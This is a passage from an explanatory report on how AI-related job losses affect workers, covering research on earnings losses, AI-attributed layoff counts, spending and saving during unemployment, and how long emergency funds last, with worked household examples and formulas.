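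In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) measured the technology more directly by comparing the text of patents for major inventions with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They counted a technology as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the others. They then followed workers' earnings in American Social Security records from 1978 to 2016, including those of people who changed employer or occupation.

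Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of exposed workers in both factories and offices, with or without a college degree. More than half of the average loss came from an increase in what Kogan and colleagues call job destruction, in which a worker changes employer and earnings fall sharply. As with the German plant closures, workers' characteristics did little to predict the loss.

Goldman found that younger workers did better, but Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology reduced earnings by similar amounts at all ages. Both results can be true because Goldman looked at workers who had lost a job, while Kogan and colleagues looked at everyone in an exposed occupation, including those who kept their jobs. For example, young workers might recover better from a layoff but lose their jobs more often, though neither study tests that explanation.

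Labour-augmenting technology raised employment and the earnings of new entrants, but the earnings of existing workers fell modestly. The fall was concentrated among older and better-paid workers, perhaps because their experience was with the old methods. An experienced worker can therefore lose income even when new technology creates jobs in the same occupation.

Neither paper measured how long people searched for work, so the estimate of an extra month comes from Goldman's two studies. They reached similar answers using different surveys, which gives the estimate some support, but both compare occupations that differ in ways other than AI exposure. Many AI-exposed jobs are in technology companies, which hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back as interest rates rose. Someone who lost a software job in 2025 might have faced a long search even without AI.

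### How many layoffs has AI caused?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its report *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026) shows that employers attributed 116,175 cuts to AI from January to August 2026. That was 22% of all announced cuts and more than they attributed to any other reason. By the end of September, the number attributed to AI had reached 120,136.

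The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 142 in December 2025, averaged about 14,500 a month from January to August 2026, and was only 3,462 in August. In October it was about 1,200, according to a Goldman analysis that Wilkins (2026) describes in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. These swings more likely reflect a few large announcements and changes in how companies explain cuts than changes in AI's ability to do office work, which can hardly have risen and fallen that much in ten months.

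The reasons companies give for job cuts can overstate or understate AI's role. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may automate work and call the cuts "restructuring", the reason given for 73,649 cuts in the same report. Total announced cuts outside government were 15% lower than in the same months of 2025, so some of the cuts blamed on AI might have happened without it.

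The report also counts announced job cuts, not people who have lost their jobs. Some of these cuts take place over several years, and some may never happen. But the report omits companies that automate gradually by leaving vacancies unfilled.

Even if AI caused all 120,136 job cuts blamed on it, the number is small. At October 2026's rate, about 14 million Americans move from work into unemployment in nine months, so these cuts would be less than 1% of the total. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Goldman's total of 208,000 AI-attributed cuts with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers. As with the telephone exchanges, new jobs in one place do not necessarily help the people who lost jobs in another, and few laid-off customer service agents can become electricians before their savings run out.

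Evidence from job advertisements also conflicts. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found little connection between jobs' exposure to AI and the fall in advertisements for them. Advertisements for the most exposed jobs began to fall before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

Workers in an exposed occupation face a longer job search if employers in that field are hiring less, whether the reason is AI or interest rates, so they can decide how much to save without knowing how many layoffs AI has caused. The cause matters more for how long the slowdown lasts, because hiring usually recovers after interest rates fall but may not recover for tasks that AI has taken over.

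### Young people who were never hired

The clearest sign of AI's effect on employment so far is among workers early in their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

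Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

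The gap came from less hiring. A wave of layoffs would have made young workers in the most exposed occupations more likely to leave their jobs, but their rate of leaving fell, and by no less than the rate in the least exposed ones. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 18 points relative to the least exposed, but adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves this to 9 points, which could be due to chance. A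 weak market for graduates might be the real cause, or AI might be weakening that market, since it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

A graduate who cannot find a first job has less protection than someone who has been laid off. The graduate has no former employer to pay severance, and many new graduates have not earned enough to qualify for unemployment benefit.

Suppose two 23-year-olds in Washington State each spend $2,000 a month and have $4,000 in savings. One has just lost a job that paid $1,000 a week and receives unemployment benefits of about $500 a week, or $2,170 a month before tax. The benefits roughly cover that person's spending for up to 26 weeks and leave the savings largely untouched. The other has never had a steady job, receives no benefits and runs out of money after two months.

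Many young people can move in with their parents, as many telephone operators did, which can reduce their shortfall to a few hundred dollars a month. The parents then bear part of the cost and may need larger savings themselves. Young people who start work late also start saving late, so they are likely to have little in the bank if they lose a job later.

This is consistent with Goldman's finding that young workers recovered better in the past, because Goldman studied only people who already had jobs. But it raises doubt about whether young workers will recover as well in future. They used to limit their losses by moving into jobs with more analytical work, and some of those jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. If employers stop hiring beginners for them, displaced young workers will find it harder to make that move.

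The October results are more encouraging, since workers under 35 still found full-time work sooner than older ones. However, that group includes people with ten years of experience as well as recent graduates, so the results are a poor guide to how long a 22-year-old with no experience will take to find a first job.

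## How unemployed households spend their savings

In the earlier examples, a household keeps spending $5,000 a month after its pay stops. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, studied the bank records of 182,000 American households that received unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. Spending fell by only about 6% when someone became unemployed, and households made a larger cut when their benefits ran out.

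### Spending month by month

Ganong and Noel worked with the research institute of JPMorgan Chase, a bank where about 27 million households had a checking account. They identified households whose accounts received unemployment benefits directly from a state agency, then tracked their monthly income and spending. They kept only households that made at least five payments a month from their accounts, to exclude people who did most of their banking elsewhere. Their main analysis covers the 17 states where benefits lasted exactly six months.

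The sample leaves out jobless people who never claimed benefits and claimants who chose a prepaid card over a bank transfer. Those who chose the card were probably more than half of all claimants, though the households in the sample had similar incomes to claimants in general. "Spending" means everyday purchases such as groceries, fuel, clothing and meals out, but not cars or mortgage payments.

| Stage | Household income (100 = before job loss) | Change in everyday spending |
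|---|---|---|
| Benefits begin | 83 | −6% |
| Each further month on benefits | 83 | Less than −1% |
| Benefits run out | 54 | −12% |

*Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2017), an earlier draft, put the last drop at 13%. Income held up fairly well because most households had other money coming in. The person who lost the job had typically earned about 64% of the household's pay, so a household with only one earner would lose much more of its income.

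When unemployment began, the average household lost $470 a month in income and cut everyday spending by $158, about a third as much. Credit cards covered little of the difference, since balances on Chase cards rose by about $20 a month. Households that used all six months of benefits drew down their assets by an average of $1,389 in that time. Ganong and Noel estimate that the median claimant started with about $4,100 in liquid savings, so many households probably still had some money left when they made their largest spending cut.

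When benefits ended, households cut spending on necessities. Grocery spending dropped by 16%, out-of-pocket medical spending by 14% and drugstore purchases by 15%. Households largely kept up their payments for utilities, insurance and debts. Spending stayed lower for at least five months, so people were not just using up food they had already bought.

In Florida, where benefits lasted four months at the time, spending fell sharply after four months rather than six. This suggests that the fall was caused by benefits ending, and not by something else that happens after six months without work, such as employers losing interest. New Jersey pays benefits so quickly that many people received their last paycheck and first benefit payment in the same week. Recipients' average income there rose by 10% for a month and then fell back, and their spending rose and fell with it, although they knew the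 extra money was a one-off.

### Why a careful planner would cut sooner

The end of benefits is one of the few events in a job search with a known date, and the chance of reaching it rises with each week a person stays unemployed. By the rough estimates for Americans who permanently lost a job, about one in four are still unemployed after six months. Of those still looking after ten weeks, about 40% will still be unemployed at six months, and of those still looking after 21 weeks, almost 75% will be. *Consumer spending during unemployment*, Ganong and Noel's summary for Microeconomic Insights, also gives 75% for people in the bank data who had been unemployed for five months.

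The bank data show that spending falls suddenly in the month when benefits stop, with little gradual decline before then. Given these odds, a careful planner would save part of the benefits and spend a little less each month, which would avoid the sudden fall.

A lack of credit, which economists have often used to explain such reactions, cannot explain a reaction to an expected fall in income. Someone who expects a tax rebate in June but cannot borrow in May has to wait for the money before spending it, whereas preparing for a fall in income only requires leaving money in the bank. In Ganong and Noel's simulations, even a household that plans ahead but starts with no savings and cannot borrow cuts its spending gradually before benefits end.

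Disappointment at not finding a job doesn't fully explain why spending falls when unemployment benefits end. People find jobs more often in the last month of benefits (26% do, compared with 19% the month before), so failing to find one then is bad news, but the increase in job-finding would have to be more than twice as large to explain the fall in spending. Extra time for cooking and bargain-hunting doesn't explain it either, because people have no more free time after benefits end than before.

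Present bias fits better. It means giving extra weight to the current month over all later ones, and economists often describe it like this:

**value of a spending plan = enjoyment this month + β × (δ × enjoyment next month + δ² × enjoyment the month after + …)**

Here δ measures ordinary impatience and is usually a little below 1, while β is 1 for a careful planner. If β is 0.5, next month counts for about half as much as this month. But seen from today, months seven and eight count almost equally. So the person sincerely intends to start saving next month, then puts it off again when next month arrives.

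A model in which everyone behaves this way predicts far larger falls in spending than actually occur. Ganong and Noel matched actual spending well by assuming that about a quarter of people have a β of about 0.5 and the rest are close to careful planners. The present-biased share rises to a third among those still unemployed in the fifth month, because present-biased people also put off looking for work. The same mixture predicted spending in Florida considerably better than a model with only careful planners.

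Inattention is another possibility. People who find it tiring to think about future income may act as if the coming loss will be smaller than it is, and then have to cut their spending sharply when it arrives. In the 2017 draft, this model also produces a fall in spending at the right time, but it predicts too much cutting in the two months beforehand. It is also a little hard to believe that people overlook the end of their main income.

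The two explanations suggest different precautions. For someone who is inattentive, a reminder of when benefits end might be enough. Someone who keeps postponing would do better to set up an automatic transfer of part of each benefit payment into a separate account.

### Households with more savings

Ganong and Noel divided households into three equal groups by how many months of spending their liquid savings would cover. The group with the smallest buffer cut spending more than the others, both when unemployment began and when benefits ended. Households with more savings used them to avoid some of the cuts.

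But even the group with the most savings cut spending when benefits ended. This is hard to explain with the present-bias model if people with large savings are mostly careful planners. Some of them may have been unwilling to spend money they had set aside for retirement or a house, but bank records do not show what people were saving for.

Danish households relied more on their savings. In *How do Households Respond to Job Loss?*, Andersen, Jensen and colleagues linked records from Denmark's largest bank to government registers and followed people for two years after a job loss. Households covered 30% of the lost income by cutting spending and 50% by saving less in liquid assets. The 50% includes money they withdrew and money they would otherwise have deposited. A household that normally saves $1,000 a month can therefore lose $1,000 of monthly income without drawing on its fund.

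Savings help less in a very long spell of unemployment. In *How Do Households Cope with the Loss of Earnings Following Job Loss?*, Dickens, Sederberg and Triest (2018) concluded from American survey data that most households probably could not get through such a spell without a substantial cut in their standard of living.

### Whether savings lengthen the search

Someone who can pay the rent can afford to wait for a better offer, so savings may themselves make a job search longer. Economists have long known that people with higher unemployment benefits take longer to find work, and have usually blamed weaker incentives, since benefits reduce what a person gains by taking a job. Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, argued that most of the delay has another cause: benefits give people money to live on, which makes them less desperate. Chetty's model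 separates the two effects on how hard a person searches:

**effect of a higher benefit = effect of extra cash − effect of a higher wage**

An extra dollar of unemployment benefits gives the recipient another dollar to spend. It also reduces the financial gain from working by a dollar, just as a lower wage would. The extra cash makes little difference to someone with plenty of savings, so only the weaker incentive to work matters. For someone with no savings, the cash itself can matter a great deal.

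To test this, Chetty studied American men who claimed benefits between 1985 and 2000. Their median liquid wealth, minus debts such as credit card balances, was $128 in 1990 dollars. In states and years with high benefits, 68% of the poorest quarter were still unemployed after 15 weeks, compared with 55% where benefits were low. Benefit levels made almost no difference among the wealthier half.

Severance pay is a cleaner test because people keep it even if they find a job the next day, so it does not weaken the incentive to search. In surveys of 2,441 men, 75% of those with severance were still out of work after ten weeks, compared with 68% of those without, adjusting for years in the old job. Chetty reports that severance reduced the job-finding rate at the start of the search by 46% to 49% among men likely to have little wealth, and had little or no effect on the others. The surveys did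 not collect data on savings, so Chetty predicted wealth from age, pay, education and marital status.

Chetty combines the two tests and estimates that cash accounts for about 60% of the effect of benefits on how long people search for work. The weakness is that employers decide who gets severance, and firms that pay it may employ people who would have searched longer anyway.

Until 2003, Austrian workers laid off after at least three years in a job received two months' pay, while those just short of three years got nothing. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) used this cutoff as a natural experiment in *Cash-on-hand and competing models of intertemporal behavior*, comparing workers on either side of it in records of more than half a million people who had lost their jobs. The payment reduced the job-finding rate by 8% to 12%.

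Card and colleagues also studied a rule that gave some workers 30 weeks of benefits instead of 20. Workers with the longer entitlement found jobs 5% to 9% more slowly during the first 20 weeks, before they had received any of the extra money. Some people evidently plan ahead, so a mixture of planners and procrastinators fits this result better than the assumption that everyone lives from one payment to the next.

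Card and colleagues found that the longer searches had little or no effect on the quality of the next job, including its pay and how long it lasted. This weakens one common argument for a large emergency fund, that it lets people hold out for a better offer. People who use the time to retrain may still gain, since the Austrian figures are averages over ordinary job searches.

It is harder to say whether the extra weeks are worthwhile. Chetty sees them as mostly beneficial because, if people search longer when given unconditional money, they were probably rushing back to work only because they were short of cash. This assumes people choose well. If some are putting off searching because they dislike it, as Ganong and Noel's model implies, part of the delay is a mistake that uses up their savings.

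The cost is modest in either case. Americans who permanently lose a job are unemployed for about five months on average. If a fund reduced their job-finding rate by 10% throughout the search, the average would rise by about 17 days. The example household would spend about $2,800 in those extra days, less than a quarter of the $12,000 it would get from an Austrian-style payment.

### Saving before the job ends

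Workers who see a layoff coming save very little for it on average. *Saving and Portfolio Allocation Before and After Job Loss* (Basten, Fagereng and Telle, 2012) used Norwegian tax records to follow 5,513 couples in which the man became unemployed between 1999 and 2003. In the three years before the job loss, the average couple built up just over $1,000 in extra financial wealth, equal to about a week of the man's pay. The couples also moved some money from shares into safer assets, mainly bank deposits.

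According to the published version of *Saving and portfolio allocation before and after job loss* (2016), couples lost about $12,500 in after-tax pay after a job loss and used about $3,000 of their savings. Savings replaced 24% of the lost income, and the money put aside beforehand replaced only 8%.

These averages combine couples who had been warned with couples who had not, and those who had been warned may have saved much more. Norwegians also had less need to save, because benefits typically replaced 62% of earnings and lasted at least two years. Some people may have saved because they were planning to leave their jobs, though Basten and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 1,075 men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. That group was too small for precise estimates.

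American workers have some idea of their risk of losing their job, but they learn most of what they know late. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used a survey that asked workers, mostly in their fifties and early sixties, to estimate their percentage chance of losing their job in the next 12 months. The average answer was 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost their jobs. Still, a worker who said 50% was about 4 percentage points more likely to lose their job than a similar worker who said zero.

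Hendren estimates that about 80% of the information about a coming job loss arrives in the final year before it, and about 10% in the year before that. Households reacted to the early signs. Food spending fell by 2.7% between two years and one year before unemployment, while the worker was still employed and income had not fallen. Spouses of workers who put their risk of losing their job above 50% were about 2 percentage points more likely to have started working, compared with a normal rate of 3.9%.

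If the example household cut all its spending by 2.7%, it would save $135 a month, or $1,620 a year, which is about a third of one month's spending. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, also found that workers' expectations predicted job loss, but found little evidence that households that had expected it cut their consumption any less afterwards. This may be because households save so little beforehand.

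Workers' private knowledge also helps explain why they can rarely buy insurance against losing a job. The people who most want it already expect to be laid off, so an insurer has to charge everyone a high price. PayCheck Guardian began selling such policies in 2008 and stopped the next year. Hendren estimates that insurers would have to charge over 300% more than the average worker's expected payout to break even, while workers would accept a markup of about 60%. For most people, state benefits and their own savings are the only protection.

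### Planning for the end of benefits

The bank data suggest that a household should not count on spending much less after losing its pay. The sole earner in Washington State has $15,000 in savings and would receive $23,400 in pre-tax benefits over six months. The table shows how long that $38,400 would last under different plans.

| Plan | Monthly spending on benefits | Monthly spending afterwards | Money lasts |
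|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | $5,000 | $5,000 | 7.7 months |
| Average cuts in the bank data | $4,700 | $4,140 | 8.5 months |
| Average cut at first, then whatever a full year requires | $4,700 | $1,700 | 12 months |
| Equal spending for a full year | $3,200 | $3,200 | 12 months |

The average spending cuts make savings last less than a month longer. That is an overestimate, because the calculation applies the cuts to all spending, while households cut groceries much more than bills and debt payments.

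Making the money last a year takes much larger cuts, and their size depends on when the household starts. If it waits until benefits end, it has to live on $1,700 a month for the second half of the year. If it starts immediately, it can spend $3,200 a month all year. That is less than the $3,900 a month it receives in benefits, so its savings would grow by $700 a month until the benefits stopped.

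Few households would want to cut spending by more than a third on the day of a layoff, when they have about a three-in-four chance of leaving unemployment within six months. As a compromise, a household could make the average cut first and a deeper one after ten weeks, when the chance of still being unemployed after benefits run out has risen to about 40%. It could then spend about $2,840 a month for the rest of the year. It would need to plan in advance which bills to drop, since rent and loan payments are hard to reduce quickly.

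In Florida, benefits stop after 12 weeks, when about half of permanent job losers are still looking for work. Spread over a year, savings and benefits together would give the same household only $1,525 a month. Cutting spending early would help, but it could not make up for the missing benefits.

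## How much workers in AI-exposed jobs have saved

The household in the earlier examples has $15,000 saved, enough for three months of its spending. Only about half of working-age Americans have enough savings to cover at least three months of their own spending. Workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to have more savings than other workers, but they include several million secretaries and clerks, whose savings are usually modest.

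### Who has three months of expenses

In October 2025, 55% of American adults said they had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026). Another 15% could have managed by borrowing, selling assets or using other savings. The remaining 30% could not have covered three months by any of these means.

| Family income | Have a three-month fund | Age | Have a three-month fund |
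|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 21% | 18–29 | 37% |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 39% | 30–44 | 49% |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 55% | 45–59 | 55% |
| $100,000 or more | 75% | 60 and over | 71% |

The overall figure includes retired people, who have no job to lose. The three groups under 60 average 47%.

Some of these funds may be hard to use. Only half of adults said they could pay a $2,000 bill immediately from savings, though three months of expenses are far more than that for most families. Only 38% could immediately pay $5,000, which is less than one month's take-home pay for the example household. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people may be counting retirement accounts as part of these funds, which they would use after losing a job but not for a car repair. Early withdrawals from those accounts often incur a tax penalty.

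Totals differ somewhat in other surveys. The FINRA Foundation, a financial education charity, found that 46% of adults had three months of expenses saved in 2024, down from 53% in 2021 but up from 36% in 2009 (cited in 24/7 Wall St., *Only 46% of Americans Have a Three-Month Emergency Fund*, 2026). The Financial Health Network, a nonprofit, found in 2026 that 40% of households had less than three months of expenses in liquid accounts, and 23% had less than one month (cited in Hooray News, *Refilling an Emergency Fund Often Takes More Than a Year, Study Finds*, 2026). It also classed 17% of households as "financially vulnerable", the highest share since at least 2018 (cited in Berry, *Consumers' financial vulnerability hits record high*, 2026).

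People who lose their jobs may have less saved than any of these averages. In Ganong and Noel's bank data from 2014 to 2016, the median person claiming unemployment benefits started with about $4,100 in liquid savings.

Having three months of savings rather than one matters a lot. The table shows how long each amount would last the example household, which has one earner and spends $5,000 a month. The last column uses the earlier rough estimates for people who permanently lost a job.

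| Savings | State | Money lasts | Job losers still unemployed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Florida | 1.3 months | About 80% |
| $5,000 | Washington | 4.5 months | Over a third |
| $15,000 | Florida | 3.7 months | Over 40% |
| $15,000 | Washington | 7.7 months | About a fifth |

In Goldman's studies, people displaced from AI-exposed jobs looked for work about a month longer than others, so more of them would run out of money.

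JPMorganChase's *Building financial security and resilience* points out that many households have too little spare income to build a fund quickly. A household that takes home $3,000 a month and spends $2,900 would need more than seven years to save three months of spending ($8,700), compared with 15 months for the example household to save $15,000.

JPMorganChase also notes that households with plenty of spare income might feel comfortable with a small fund, because they can pay for an emergency out of their next few paychecks. They could cover a broken boiler this way, but a layoff would stop the paychecks. Well-paid workers in exposed jobs could easily overlook this and save too little.

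### An index of how well workers could cope

Surveys of emergency funds rarely break the results down by occupation. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined savings data with other information to estimate how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. These occupations cover 95.9% of the American workforce. Their "adaptive capacity" index has four parts:

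- Net liquid wealth is the median wealth of people in the occupation, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, and subtracting unsecured debts such as credit card balances.
- Skill transferability is how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations. Large occupations, and those that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow by 2034, get more weight.
- Job density is the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation live.
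- Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score because older people tend to have more trouble finding new work.

Manning and Aguirre converted each part into a standard score, which shows how far the occupation is above or below average, and gave all four equal weight:

**average score = (wealth + transferability + job density − share aged 55 or over) ÷ 4**

They then scored each occupation from 0 to 100. A score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers.

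AI exposure is measured here with existing estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model of GPT-4's generation could help a person do in half the time. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and later models can do much more, so these estimates probably understate current exposure. The comparison between occupations depends only on how they rank by exposure, and that ranking may have changed less than the exposure levels.

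Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million would be in the bottom quarter, so exposed workers are better placed than average to adapt.

Savings are the main reason workers in AI-exposed jobs are better placed to cope with displacement. The correlation between exposure and wealth is 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is 0.43 for job density and 0.23 for transferable skills. However, workers in exposed occupations are slightly older, which makes displacement harder to cope with.

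| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants, except executive | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

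These scores depend on more than savings. Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers have high net liquid wealth but only moderate scores among exposed occupations, because their skills are relatively specialised or their workforce is older. Someone in one of these jobs may have large savings and still need most of them for a long job search.

About 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion Brookings Institution report by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). These workers make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. If one of those employers cut its office staff, many people with similar experience would be looking for work in the same small town.

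### Why the estimate fell from 6.1 million to 3.3 million

Manning and Aguirre also published the study as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), where the number of exposed and poorly placed workers is 3.3 million instead of 6.1 million. The chapter covers 300 occupations instead of 356 and 91.9% of the workforce instead of 95.9%. Its abstract does not explain the change.

Leaving out occupations could remove some of these workers from the total. It would also change how the remaining occupations rank, and the total is very sensitive to that. In the January paper, just ten occupations make up the 6.1 million. Office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents account for 3.8 million of them and score between 22 and 24, just below the cutoff of 25. If office clerks alone had scored a few points higher, the total would have been 3.6 million.

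In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, Papanikolaou (2025) described the vulnerable group in the earlier September 2025 draft as including customer service workers, who are not among the ten occupations in the January paper.

The broader finding, that more exposed workers tend to have more adaptive capacity, holds up better. In the chapter, about 69% of highly exposed workers have above-median adaptive capacity, compared with 71% in the January paper. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) replicated the study using public instead of private data on local jobs and found a correlation of 0.47 between exposure and adaptive capacity, close to the original 0.50. But it built the adaptive capacity index from the same four parts, so it does not test whether the index predicts how people fare after a layoff.

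The January 2026 survey of displaced workers is a partial check on these scores. Office and administrative staff were more likely than other displaced workers to be still looking for a job, which fits their low scores. But they were about as likely to be back in work. More of them were still looking because fewer had left the labour force.

### What an occupation's average leaves out

A worker's own bank balance is a much better guide than the median for their occupation. Manning and colleagues give the example of computer network architects, who score 99. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience is probably in a better position than a 56-year-old who has spent their career at one small company in a smaller city.

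The index also measures wealth in dollars, but a household needs to know how many months its money will last. Without other income, a web designer with $40,000 who spends $8,000 a month and a secretary with $15,000 who spends $3,000 a month would both run out in five months. The designer may also lose a larger share of income, because caps on unemployment benefits affect high earners most.

Manning and Aguirre used the logarithm of wealth, so an increase from $1,000 to $10,000 raises an occupation's score as much as an increase from $10,000 to $100,000. For a household that spends $5,000 a month, the first increase covers 1.8 more months of spending and the second covers 18. The index therefore understates how much longer the wealthiest workers could go without pay.

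This wealth may not be easy to spend. The definition does not subtract retirement accounts, and it includes shares, which can fall in value in the same recession that causes layoffs. It also leaves out home equity, which Papanikolaou notes is the main form of saving for many households. Excluding home equity makes sense for someone who needs cash within days, but a homeowner with months of warning might be able to borrow against the house before the job ends.

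Papanikolaou also objects to the equal weighting, because it implies that an unusually young workforce can make up for unusually low savings. Being younger may help someone find a job sooner, but they still have to pay rent until then. He would prefer weights based on how much each characteristic has helped displaced workers in the past.

Even good weights might become inaccurate if AI affects many occupations at once. Most of the research behind the index studied local layoffs, after which workers could move to similar jobs elsewhere. A financial analyst's skills are transferable today partly because they are useful in marketing, accounting and management. If employers in all those fields needed fewer people, the analyst would have fewer jobs to move to and would depend more on savings.

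### Workers worried about AI expect to save less

An American survey found that workers worried about AI were saving less, although people who fear for their jobs would be expected to save more. A dollar is worth more to a household when its pay has stopped than when it has money left over each month, so a household gains more from saving as a layoff becomes more likely.

Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than workers who did not to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, according to the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (2026), by Cecelia Chapleau, Daniel Cooper and Rees Hagler. The comparison accounts for income, age, recent changes in saving and many other characteristics. The data come from a national survey of about 1,300 household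 heads, conducted in December 2024 and again in December 2025, and the analysis includes only people with jobs. Among them, the percentage who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings rose from 11% to 21% between the two surveys.

Some of the worried workers may have had nothing to spare. About 41% of all workers in the 2025 survey said they could not afford the same goods and services as the year before. Of these, 35% expected to save a lower share, compared with 11% of the others. After the economists adjusted for other differences, they compared each group with people who had neither problem. People who could afford less but were not worried about AI were 13 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. The difference was nearly twice as large for people with both problems.

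Another possible explanation is that they expected to lose their jobs soon. The question covered the whole next year, including any months without pay. Suppose the example household, which normally saves 17% of its take-home pay, expects its earner to work for seven months and then spend five months on Washington's unemployment benefits. Even if it cut its spending by $300 a month for the whole year, its saving rate would fall to about 8%, counting the benefits as income and ignoring tax on them. A careful planner in this position would report that they expected to save less.

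That explanation requires people to think a layoff is likely within months, and the survey results do not show how many did. Present bias, which helped explain why spending falls suddenly when benefits end, might also contribute, since people who keep putting off saving would not respond much to a distant risk. But it does not easily explain why worried workers would expect to save less than everyone else.

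The size of the effect is uncertain. In 2025, about 10% of respondents feared losing their own job to AI, so the worried group was probably no more than about 130 people. Between 2024 and 2025, the share expecting a lower saving rate rose by 10 percentage points among workers without this fear and hardly changed among worried workers, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from about 15 points to about 5.

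Worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely than younger workers who were not worried to expect a lower saving rate. In Goldman's study of AI-exposed jobs, displaced workers aged 35 and over took longer than younger ones to return to full-time work, so the people most likely to need a large fund may be among the least likely to add to it. Older workers who had used AI in their jobs were less pessimistic about saving, perhaps because they already had more money or expected to find another job easily.

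All of these answers are expectations, and people may have saved more or less than they expected. Norwegian couples did build up extra savings before a job loss, but only about a week of the man's pay. Broader American data also show little sign of a rush to save. According to the Federal Reserve, the share of adults with at least a minor concern about finding or keeping a job rose from 37% in 2024 to 42% in 2025, but the share with a three-month fund stayed at 55%.

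### How long households take to rebuild their savings

A household that uses its emergency savings may not have rebuilt them before the next layoff. *When the Buffer Is Tested*, a November 2026 brief from the Financial Health Network, followed American households from 2018 to 2026. Hooray News reports that 37% of households whose emergency savings fell had not rebuilt them to their starting level two years later.

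The researchers sorted savings into five levels, from less than one week of expenses to six months or more, and compared each household's level from one year to the next. In an average year, 21% of households moved down and 23% moved up. Of those that moved down, 46% had recovered by the next year's survey, but fewer than a third had recovered by then and also stayed at or above their old level afterward.

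The true recovery rate may be lower because people often guess how many weeks their savings would last. Someone who guesses too low one year and correctly the next would appear to have lost savings and rebuilt them. On the other hand, the figures cover every kind of setback. Divorce or separation was the event most strongly linked to a fall in savings, followed by frequent swings in income.

Steady pay helped households rebuild their savings about as much as high pay did. Households whose income often changed from month to month were 8.7 percentage points less likely to have rebuilt their savings within a year than those with a steady income. The gap between households earning at least $100,000 and those earning under $30,000 was 7.9 points. Displaced workers who go through temporary jobs before finding a permanent one may therefore have pay too irregular for them to save much, even if their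 total pay recovers.

Displaced workers may also earn less in their next job, which leaves them less to save. At its old pay, the example household would be among the 63% that recover within two years. With take-home pay 12% lower, it would have replaced only $6,720 of its $15,000 fund after two years. If the new job is also exposed to AI, the household could face another layoff with less than half its original savings.

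Small funds still seem to help. Among households with less than one week of expenses saved, 61% had at least one hardship in the next year, such as paying the rent late or worrying that food would run out, compared with 8% of those with six months or more saved. Much of that difference must come from income and other advantages, since people with six months of savings usually earn more. Half of the households that started with less than one month saved had moved up at least one savings level a year later, so a low balance is often temporary.

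## If paid work does not come back

The calculations so far assume that the earner eventually finds another job, so savings only have to last until then. If machines could do almost any job more cheaply than a person, savings would have to replace the wage permanently. No country has experienced this, so the evidence comes from economic models rather than records of displaced workers.

### What it costs to replace a wage

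If savings must cover a fixed number of years, the amount a household needs is:

**W = C × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r**

W is the savings at the start, C is the yearly gap between spending and any remaining income, n is the number of years, and r is the real return, meaning the yearly return after inflation. Each year the household spends the return and some of the savings, which reach zero after n years. If the money has to last indefinitely, the household can spend only the return:

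**W = C ÷ r**

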